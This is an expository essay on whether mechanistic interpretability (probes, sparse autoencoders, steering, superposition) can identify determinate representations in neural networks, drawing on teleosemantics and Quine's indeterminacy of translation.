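# Whether mechanistic interpretability can identify determinate internal representations in neural networks

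## Networks, activations and the claim that they represent

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. Researchers in the field often say that a network's internal states represent things. For example, they may say that one state of a language model represents that the subject of a sentence is plural, or that another represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers have long asked whether there is one correct answer to what a word or brain state represents, and the same question applies to these networks. A representation is determinate when there is a single fact about which state does the representing and what it represents, rather than several equally good candidates.

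A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is an activation, and each place in the list is, roughly, one neuron. In a large language model, each list contains thousands of numbers.

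A layer with three neurons is enough to show the idea. Suppose it produces these activations for the openings of four sentences:

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| The dog | (0, 3, 1) |
| The dogs | (2, 5, 1) |
| The cat | (3, 0, 1) |
| The cats | (5, 2, 1) |

Each list is a point in a three-dimensional space, the activation space of the layer. Going from singular to plural adds (2, 2, 0) in both cases, so the plural corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0). No single neuron separates singular from plural. The first neuron's values are 0 and 3 for the singulars and 2 and 5 for the plurals, so the ranges overlap, as do the second neuron's. But the sum of the two neurons' values is 3 for both singulars and 7 for both plurals. The same pair also distinguishes the animals, since the first value minus the second is −3 for dogs and 3 for cats.

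Each activation in the table is therefore a vector for the animal, plus a vector for the plural if there is one. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general form of this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, under which every concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Real networks follow it only in part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

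### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. The researcher collects labelled inputs, records the activation for each and fits a rule, usually a weighted sum and a threshold. For the toy layer, one such rule is "Add the first two numbers and answer 'plural' if the sum exceeds 5". A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that later layers extract it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with the example of refusal, in which a chat model declines a request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the model represents it there.

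A probe can only look for properties that the researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, b a fixed offset, each dᵢ a direction in activation space and fᵢ(x) the amount of that direction in this particular activation. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero for any one input. Researchers call the dictionary items features, and they name a feature by reading the texts on which its amount is high. In general, a feature is a supposed unit of representation inside a network, usually a direction.

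SAE training does not use what the network later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers can then use the effects on the output as a check. The reconstructions are also imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items. The model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. SAEs have since improved, but Barez and colleagues still warn that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without capturing the computation that produced them.

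An intervention changes an activation deliberately, to see how the output changes. Adding a direction is steering. Add (2, 2, 0) to the toy activation for "The dog" and the result is (2, 5, 1), exactly the activation for "The dogs", so if later layers receive nothing else they must carry on as they would for a plural subject, with "bark" and not "barks". Removing something is ablation. To ablate a direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

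h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (1, 1, 0), "The dog" and "The dogs" both become (−1.5, 1.5, 1). This removes the difference in number but keeps the difference between dogs and cats. Work on real models is similar. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that steers chat models towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the direction is the only structure in the model that affects refusal, or that it fully accounts for refusal. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

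### Why researchers moved from neurons to directions

Early work on image classifiers looked for meaning in single neurons and sometimes found it. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. One neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

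The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to one another, but four features can be represented by the arrows (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Measured along itself (multiply the numbers pairwise and add), each arrow scores 3, and along any of the other three it scores −1. If only one feature is present at a time, the scores show which one it is, despite a little interference. If two are present, each scores 2 instead of 3. If all four are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0, 0) and none of the features can be detected. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular arrows that can fit also grows very fast with the number of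 dimensions.

If this hypothesis is true, we should expect polysemantic neurons, since every neuron lies partly along many feature directions. Some older tools would also fail to find all the features because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, the standard methods for simplifying data cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. This is a main reason the field turned to sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues applied them to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

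A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, however, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the network has no superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

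### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is used both for things inside a network and for things in its input, which causes confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, gives examples from two founding papers of the field. In one, features "are connected by weights", while in the other they are mostly things that neurons respond to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The essay proposes separating the two uses with a distinction from philosophy of mind, between the vehicle of a representation, which is the state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the vehicles are printed lines and the content is the territory. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content "the subject is plural".

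The toy layer does not settle which internal state is the unit or what that state stands for. The third neuron's activation is 1 throughout the table, so the direction (1, 1, 1), with sums of 4 and 8, separates singular from plural as well as (1, 1, 0) does. The direction (1, 1, 0) might stand for a plural subject, for a noun that ends in "s", or for a coming verb without an "s". "The mice" and "The bus" would help to tell the first two apart, and "I bark" would separate the first from the third. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask more generally what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They also doubt that a network has one true division into units.

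Definitions of a feature also differ on whether it must have content. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a representation space as a feature, meaningful or not, so their definition describes only a vehicle. Barez and colleagues include content in the definition by requiring that the structure predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it.

### Three ways a reading can stay open

Sometimes researchers do not yet have the evidence to decide between accounts of a network. For example, they have trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third, such as performing one card shuffle after another. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained such a network's method in terms of matrices that stand for the shuffles. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on the blocks into which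 the shuffles can be sorted. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers both. Barez and colleagues present this history as a warning that careful work can be superseded. It is also ordinary scientific progress, and it gives no reason to think that the networks lacked a definite method.

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits several hypotheses. One of them may still be true, but in the worst case no further evidence of the same kind could show which. Suppose an engineer draws two perpendicular arrows of equal length on a sheet of paper. She picks two random numbers from the same bell curve, centered on zero, moves that far along each arrow, marks the point, and repeats this a million times. The points form a round cloud. Any other perpendicular pair of the same length would have produced the same kind of cloud, so the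 points cannot reveal which pair she used, however many she marks. If most of her numbers had been zero, the points would have formed a cross with its arms along the arrows. A sparse autoencoder relies on this kind of extra structure, so it helps only if the real features are sparse too.

How hard the problem is to solve depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which we can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

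When something is indeterminate, there is no fact about it for a test to uncover. Transformers, the usual design for language models, have a residual stream, a shared running total to which every layer adds its results. This total is a list of numbers, and nothing in the design singles out its axes. Rotating the axes and adjusting the weights that read from the stream and write to it leaves the network computing exactly what it did before. There is therefore no fact about which axes the computation really uses, just as there is no fact about whether a table is really 40 inches long or really 101.6 centimetres. This indeterminacy is harmless because a direction, such as the plural direction, is the same arrow whichever axes one measures it by. It would be far less harmless if what a direction represents were indeterminate in the same way.

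Neural networks are a good case for asking whether representations are determinate, because uncertainty about them is harder to attribute to limited measurement than uncertainty about brains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a network, can compute every output and can intervene anywhere with exact precision. Researchers must still posit the features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. If two interpretations still fit equally well given all this access, better measurement is unlikely to decide between them.

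Willard Van Orman Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that meaning is not unique. Two complete schemes for translating a language could fit everything its speakers do and still disagree, with no fact to make either one correct. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) likens engineers who try to find out what an opaque system designates to Quine's linguist, who faces an unknown language without a dictionary. Joshi and colleagues also cite Quine, but for the weaker claim of underdetermination, that behaviour alone admits several interpretations. Wilfrid Sellars argued that reliable indication does not amount to meaning, since a thermometer reliably indicates the temperature but has no concept of heat. Richard Rorty denied that representation explains success. In his view, saying that a belief works because it represents the world accurately only repeats that it works.

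## Conditions for an internal state to represent something

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation of the network's input. In *Use and usability*, a comparison of how several fields use the word, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that in this loosest sense a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Causes and effects also represent each other in this sense. If saying that a direction in activation space represents the plural meant only this, the claim would be easy to establish and would explain very little.

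In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat information and use as the conditions on which theories have converged, and the possibility of error as something that a theory must then explain.

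### One state and three tests

An internal state might be said to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Such a state would be useful to a language model, which should favour "waves" over "wave" after "The man with the children", even though the nearest noun is plural. Linguists call an intervening noun like "children" an attractor.

The test for information is a probe. Harding measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

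I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the grammatical number of the subject, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before observing h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. Researchers cannot calculate H(Z | h) directly, but it is never larger than a probe's expected loss. If a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on new sentences, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.85 bits of information about grammatical number.

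Information in this sense belongs to the pattern of activations across many sentences. A single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. A probe is one way, but later layers may use another, and researchers can't directly observe which. Harding therefore treats successful probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might decode the activation, and recommends training several.

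To test for use, a researcher ablates information about number. Probes for number should become less certain, probes for other properties should change little, and the output should get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation moves both to 50%, the model was using the information. If it instead yields 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output has changed but the verb still agrees with the subject, so the result is not evidence that the state encodes number.

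It is difficult to remove one piece of information without disturbing others. An ablation might make "waves" and "wave" equally likely because it also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, so that the model could no longer identify the subject, let alone its number. The toy layer of the previous section avoided this problem because the difference between dogs and cats was at right angles to the plural direction. If the animals had differed by (1, 0, 0) instead, removing the direction (1, 1, 0) would have left a difference of (0.5, −0.5, 0), and a later layer that reads the first neuron would receive only half the original difference.

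In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues (2022) looked for encodings of number that a model actually uses, and found that erasing the information impaired subject–verb agreement. They trained a linear probe, removed what it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until linear probes failed. Harding considers this method too weak, because a non-linear probe may still recover the property, and too strong, because the removal may disturb information about other properties. Later researchers have traced the circuits behind agreement in language models, and Millière and Buckner conclude that the evidence for representations of syntax is converging.

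A state can pass both tests and still be little more than a relay. Pressing a doorbell changes the current in a wire. The current carries information about the button, and the bell depends on it, but few people would say that the current represents the button or could be mistaken about it. The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that researchers were calling practically any causal intermediary between a network's input and output a representation, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the complaint and adds the requirement that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. For example, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes. Attributing to it a goal and a sense of the layout explains all of them at once, whereas a purely physical account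 would need a different explanation for each. Attributing a representation of number to the network similarly explains its behaviour across sentences of many shapes. But robustness comes in degrees, so the number state differs from the current in the doorbell wire only by degree.

The possibility of error may more clearly distinguish states that represent something from states that don't. Suppose the model continues "The man with the children" with "wave", and a probe classifies the activation as plural. If a researcher shifts the activation until the probe classifies it as singular, without changing the other information, and the model now produces "waves", this is evidence that the state had the wrong value and that this value caused the wrong verb.

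An early experiment came close to this. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a type of language model that transformers have since replaced. Probes on its upper layer identified the number correctly 90% of the time when the model preferred the right verb, and 62% of the time when it preferred the wrong one. The researchers then used the probes to adjust the activations just after the subject, and the model's accuracy rose considerably. However, Harding distinguishes a state that misrepresents number from one that has no information about it, and 62% is above the 50% expected from guessing, so it does not by itself show misrepresentation. In the failed sentences, probe accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the information had gone, but a two-way probe that is reliably below chance is identifying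 the opposite number, as one would expect from misrepresentation.

Millière and Buckner stress that the correction test needs a prior standard of correctness. Harding supplies one by stipulating the task and a measure of how good each output is. That standard is enough for an engineer who wants the model's verbs to agree with their subjects, but it comes from the engineer.

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds it redundant for its own purposes. Yetman argues that a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. A driver who keeps to the highways does well with a map of Toronto that has only the highways right, and someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. This is a good objection to the idea that misrepresentation alone explains failure. But Yetman can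 call one map accurate and the other mostly inaccurate only because he already knows what they are maps of, so his examples do not remove the need for correctness conditions.

The correction test also depends on an assumption about what the state represents. When the model wrongly favours "wave" and the probe reads "plural", the state is wrong if it represents the number of the subject, but right if it represents the number of the nearest noun, in which case the error is in how later layers use it. Changing the state to "singular" would correct the verb under either reading. The nearest-noun reading fits other sentences poorly, because when the model gets the verb right, the state usually stays singular despite the attractor. But one could also read the state as "the subject is plural, or it is singular and followed by an attractor that makes this model choose the wrong verb". That reading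 fits both the successes and the failures, and it makes the state right every time.

### The frog, the fly and the bee

Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the problem to Jerry Fodor, who also asked why the content should be the animal rather than the pattern of light it reflects or the image on the retina.

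Measuring information more precisely does not settle what a state represents. In Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information allows exceptions, but it favours "fly or bee" over "fly" as the content of a frog's state that responds to both, because the state tracks the disjunction more closely.

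*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue aimed at interpretability researchers, gives the example of a direction that represents horses but sometimes activates in response to cows at night. A researcher who examines the inputs that activate it could wrongly conclude that the direction is polysemantic, when its response to cows is an error.

The most popular solution is teleosemantics, which ties content to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. A heart that fails to pump still has this function. Similarly, a state in a frog represents flies if it exists because it carried information about flies in the frog's ancestors. If a bee sets it off, the state has malfunctioned, and in that sense it is wrong.

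Training selects which internal states a neural network keeps. When the network produces the wrong verb form, the loss rises and training changes the weights responsible. A state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural persists because it helps the network produce the right form. This gives the state a function that does not depend on the engineer who later probes it, but the function concerns only language. It is harder to say whether a network trained on text can have states about dogs or uranium. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière name this question after the symbol grounding problem, the older puzzle of how symbols acquire meaning.

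Coelho Mollo and Millière set two requirements for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and selection must have favoured the state because it carried that information. Text can supply the information because the people who write it live in the world and respond to it. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony and books. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not require direct contact with the world through senses or movement, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists as one of five kinds of grounding.

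The disagreement is about selection. Millière and Buckner credit Patrick Butlin (2021) with the objection that predicting the next token is the wrong kind of task to give a state a function that involves the world. Training rewards a model for matching the text. If the text is "The Earth is flat", then "flat" is the correct prediction, and a state that helped to produce it performed its function.

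Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that modern chatbots are fine-tuned to give helpful and accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so the states that persist through fine-tuning do so because they carry information about the world. They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may suffice in narrow domains. For example, the legal moves in a board game depend on the position, so a model that predicts legal moves may develop states that track the board. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was, and interpretability researchers would already find it useful to know that a state is about uranium and not just about the word "uranium".

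The argument from fine-tuning is strongest where someone checks whether the answers are true. Much fine-tuning rewards the responses that human raters prefer, and raters can prefer false ones. When raters prefer the true answer, a state that tracks truth and a state that tracks what raters will accept lead to the same reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière are probably right that fine-tuning selects for something beyond the text, but showing that it selects for truth requires evidence about how the raters worked.

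Teleosemantics also implies that a researcher with complete access to a network's weights and activations would still need to know how it was trained to tell what it represents. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of a person. On a strict teleosemantic view, the duplicate's states represent nothing, since they have no history. The same would be true of a network whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match a trained model's exactly. Every probe, ablation and correction would give the same results on both networks, yet only the trained one would represent anything. Nicholas Shea softens this view by allowing a system to acquire content as it learns from its own successes and failures, but the accidental network would still have no content when it was first created.

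A commenter on the dialogue about horses and cows rejects any appeal to purposes, because people can mistake a comet for a star even if telling them apart never mattered to their ancestors. On this view, the mistake consists of the false predictions that follow, as when someone expects to see a horse in the beam of a torch and sees a cow. This account works well for people, who make predictions about horses. It works less well for a language model that has only learned to predict text, because confusing a cow at night with a horse would count as a mistake only if it made the model's predictions of words worse.

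### Maps inside a network

Structural correspondence, like correlation, can connect a state to the world. On a map, for example, the distances between marks mirror the distances between places. Shea counts both relations among those that a system can exploit in performing a task. A set of activations could correspond structurally to a domain if the distances or directions between them mirrored the relations among the things in that domain.

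Correspondence alone is too easy to find to show that an internal state represents something. For example, we can pair any four activations with four towns along a road, in any order, and call one activation "ahead of" another when its town lies further north. The activations then mirror the order of the towns, and the same method works with any other four things. Millière and Buckner therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, so that its success at its task depends on it. The road example fails this test because no layer computes anything from the relation "ahead of". Distance along a direction is a better candidate because later layers take weighted sums, which are sensitive to it. But Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in more ways than any operation on it exploits. Interventions can reveal which variations matter, as they have for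 the board positions inside Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games.

Requiring that a system exploit a correspondence rules out trivial ones, but it may still leave open what individual states represent. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were shuffled. They also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, and the score was 36%. Yetman infers that the model had learned the structure of colour space, which is plausible, although the test examined the model's answers and not its activations. But if the structure fits the rotated names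 just as well, it cannot by itself determine which point represents orange. The sixty examples determined that in the experiment, and in general something besides structure has to fix what at least some of the points represent.

Landau and Keren find the same gap in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs two networks treat as similar. Two networks could agree on every such similarity without this determining what either network's states are about. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren report that many of the similarities disappeared when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

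### Whether selection leaves one content

Selection rules out the bee, at least if snapping at bees did nothing to help the frog's ancestors. It also counts against reading the number state as "plural, or singular with an attractor that trips this model up", since the errors are not what kept the state in place. But the flies that fed those ancestors were both food and small, dark, moving things. Harding notes that some teleosemantic accounts emphasise the system that produces a state, while others emphasise the one that consumes it. The frog's eye picks out small, dark, moving things, but snapping at them is worthwhile because they are food. A frog that snaps at a dark pellet flicked past it has made a mistake if the state represents food, but not if it represents something small, dark and moving.

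The same question arises for networks. Suppose a small model is trained on text in which every plural noun ends in "s" and no singular noun does. When the trained model processes "The bus", the number state takes its plural value. The state has either misrepresented the noun's number or correctly detected the letter, and both readings fit every prediction that led training to preserve the state. One argument for the number reading is that writers chose "bark" because they had several dogs in mind, so number explains why the state was useful. A possible reply is that the network only ever responded to the letter. The training history supports both explanations, so teleosemantics needs a further principle to determine which one fixes the content.

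Real training text contains mice and buses, so this particular ambiguity should not last. More varied data leaves fewer candidates, so grammatical number is a fairly favourable case. Truth and rater approval are much harder to separate. Harding recommends experimenting on inputs that have one of two correlated properties but not the other. She adds that if researchers cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. For a teleosemanticist, even a clean result on such inputs is limited evidence if training contained nothing like them, because it shows how the state behaves now, not what training selected it for.

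A state's function also depends on which selection process counts. Language models are first trained to predict text and then tuned for other objectives, and Harding finds it unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too. Suppose the first stage favours a state because it tracks what people write about uranium, and fine-tuning later preserves it because it tracks the facts. On points that people often get wrong, the two functions require different values, so a state that is correct under one is incorrect under the other.

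People already have words for all these candidate properties. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a network's contents are partly or wholly alien, because training rewarded distinctions that help with prediction rather than the ones people care about. The number state might then represent a property that overlaps with both "plural" and "ends in s" but has no English name.

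## Quine's argument that meaning and reference are indeterminate

Even if English has words for everything a network might represent, there may be no fact about which word is the right one. Quine argued that this is true of human language too. In *Word and Object* he imagined a linguist attempting "radical translation", the translation of a completely unknown language without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. She can observe only what the speakers say and do and what happens around them.

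### What "gavagai" refers to

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". A linguist writes down "There's a rabbit" as a tentative translation and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. First she has to guess which replies express agreement. If she often hears "Evet" and "Yok", she can repeat the speaker's own statements back to him. If he usually answers "Evet", that word probably means "yes".

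Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. He chose stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt assent too. If "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, then each correctly translates the other as a whole sentence. The linguist could be wrong that their stimulus meanings match, but further questions could reveal her mistake. She can also use assent and dissent to recognise some logical words. For example, an expression means "not" if adding it to a sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent.

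The word "gavagai" is harder to translate because it might refer to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, the others are too, so speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever one the word referred to. Pointing doesn't help either, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

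The linguist could point at a rabbit, wait a minute, point at it again and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit stages, because the rabbit is at a different stage a minute later. But to ask the question, she must already have translated the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker will say "yes" even though gavagais are stages. Plurals and pronouns raise the same problem. The linguist can keep any of these readings of "gavagai" if she adjusts her other translations to match. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference.

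### The argument about whole sentences

Most sentences are not tied to particular stimulations the way "Gavagai" is. To translate the others, such as a remark about reincarnation, the linguist divides what she hears into recurring parts, pairs these parts with English words, and uses the pairings to translate new sentences. The result is a translation manual, which pairs every sentence of one language with a sentence of another. Quine thought that two manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate some sentences in incompatible ways. One translation might even be true and the other false, provided no stimulation would prompt assent to either.

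His argument has two premises:

1. The facts about what a speaker's sentences mean consist entirely of facts about how the speaker is disposed to behave, such as which sentences he would assent to in which circumstances.
2. Incompatible manuals can fit all of these dispositions.

If conflicting translation manuals can fit all of the speakers' dispositions to verbal behavior, and no other facts determine meaning, then no fact makes one manual right and the others wrong. These dispositions include how speakers would answer questions that nobody will ever ask, so more evidence would not help the linguist choose between the manuals. Quine therefore concludes that translation is indeterminate, not just underdetermined by the available evidence.

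Quine never produced two complete rival manuals because, he explained, that would mean doing all the translation twice. He argued instead from the fact that a linguist can translate few sentences directly from the stimulations that prompt them. Dolan (1967) objected that part of the evidence may leave a theory open even if all of the evidence does not. This is a fair criticism of *Word and Object*. The premise is about all of a speaker's dispositions, including the ways he connects thousands of sentences with one another, and Quine showed only that a small part of them leaves the choice of manual open. He later had something close to a proof that reference is indeterminate.

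### Swapping a cat and a dog

The proof uses proxy functions, which Quine applied to ordinary objects in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). A proxy function assigns every object a replacement, and no two objects get the same one. Suppose a world contains only a black cat named Tabitha and a larger white dog named Rex, and the function swaps them. Each name now refers to the replacement for its original referent, and each predicate applies to the replacements for the things it originally applied to.

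| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "is black" | applies to the cat | applies to the dog |
| "is larger than" | relates the dog to the cat | relates the cat to the dog |

On the usual interpretation, "Tabitha is black" is true because "Tabitha" refers to the cat and "is black" applies to the cat. On the swapped interpretation, it is true because "Tabitha" refers to the dog and "is black" applies to the dog. "Rex is black" is false on both interpretations, and "Rex is larger than Tabitha" is true on both. Since these simple sentences keep their truth values, so do the sentences we can build from them with "not", "and" and "or". "Something is black" also stays true, and "Everything is black" stays false. If we had reinterpreted only the names, "Tabitha is black" would have become a false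 statement about a white dog, but it stays true because we reinterpreted the predicates as well.

The same is true for any number of objects. Suppose a name refers to the object o and a predicate applies to the members of the set S. After the proxy function f, the name refers to f(o) and the predicate applies to the members of f(S), the set of their replacements. Because f never gives two objects the same replacement,

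f(o) ∈ f(S) if and only if o ∈ S

and the sentence that combines the name with the predicate has the same truth value as before.

Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) Quine gave a stranger example, in which "Tabitha" refers to the whole universe except the cat. People would still say "There's Tabitha" on the same occasions, and their theories would make the same predictions. A theorem of logic even lets us reinterpret a suitably formulated theory of the world so that it is only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Quine concluded that the objects of a theory matter only as nodes in its structure. He claimed only that we could replace cats with something else, and saw no point in doing so.

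A similar result holds for the tests of representation in the previous section, although Quine did not discuss neural networks. The mutual information between a network's activations h and a property Z of its input stays the same if we relabel the values of Z one to one:

I(f(Z); h) = I(Z; h)

If we can use a probe to identify which of two animals is in a picture, we can equally well use it to identify the corresponding remainder, which is the universe minus that animal. Ablating a direction would destroy both pieces of information. Probes and ablations therefore give us no reason to read a state as "cat" rather than "the universe minus the cat". Interpretability researchers never consider the second reading, and a theory of content should explain why they are right to ignore it.

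### The argument from physics

Quine complained in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970) that readers had mistaken the "gavagai" example for the basis of his doctrine. The example shows at most that the reference of individual words is inscrutable. Proxy functions also show no more than this, since they don't change the truth value of any sentence. His main argument about whole sentences starts from physics.

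Quine assumed that two physical theories can contradict each other and still agree with every possible observation. Newtonian physics provides an example, though he did not use it here. In one version, the solar system is at rest in absolute space, and in another, it moves through absolute space at a constant 5 kilometres per second. No experiment could show which is true. Now suppose we are translating the work of a physicist who speaks an unknown language. We match her observation reports with ours, and then try to translate a word she applies to the solar system. If we translate it as "at rest", we attribute the first version to her. If we translate it as "moving at 5 kilometres per second" and shift all her other words for velocity by the same amount, we attribute the second to her. Asking her won't help, since she would answer in the language we are trying to translate.

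Quine accepted that one manual might be simpler than the other. In this example, the manual with "at rest" probably is. But he thought that two manuals could also work about equally well, and then we would use whichever we happened to find first. How much indeterminacy this argument supports depends on how much of physics one thinks observation leaves open. A reader who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative theories has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those. Quine thought that the indeterminacy extended to ordinary statements about ordinary objects.

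The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this is ordinary underdetermination. Evidence never proves a scientific theory, including a theory of what people mean, so linguists should choose the best theory and take it to be true, as physicists do. Quine answered that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to this underdetermination. Even after we accept one of two physical theories that fit the evidence, we could still translate a foreign physicist as believing either one.

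This answer works only if the physical facts, including those about her brain, don't favour one translation. Quine thought that learning more about brain physiology would not help us choose between translations. He argued that we can expect different mechanisms behind genuinely different mental states, but not behind every distinction we can express in everyday language about the mind.

### Whether access to every weight helps

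Researchers have far more access to a neural network than Quine's linguist has to a speaker, but the extra access is irrelevant if meaning consists only of dispositions to behave.

Quine ignores the inside of the head for reasons to do with public language. *Pursuit of Truth* argues that we learn to speak by observing what other people say in shared situations and having them correct us. Whatever happens in our heads between these checks makes no difference to whether we have mastered the language. *Word and Object* similarly sets the brain aside because the linguist wants to know the usage that a community shares, not how one speaker's nerves produce it. Yoes reports the complaint that indeterminacy is hardly startling once one assumes behaviourism. Quine agreed that his thesis followed from behaviourism but believed that linguists had to be behaviourists.

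These reasons do not apply to the question of what a direction in activation space represents. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, and interpretability researchers want to know how they differ. For their purposes, the first premise should say that facts about what a network's states represent consist of facts about its weights, activations, training and environment. This version is much easier to accept, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, because the rival readings must now fit all of these facts and not just the network's behaviour.

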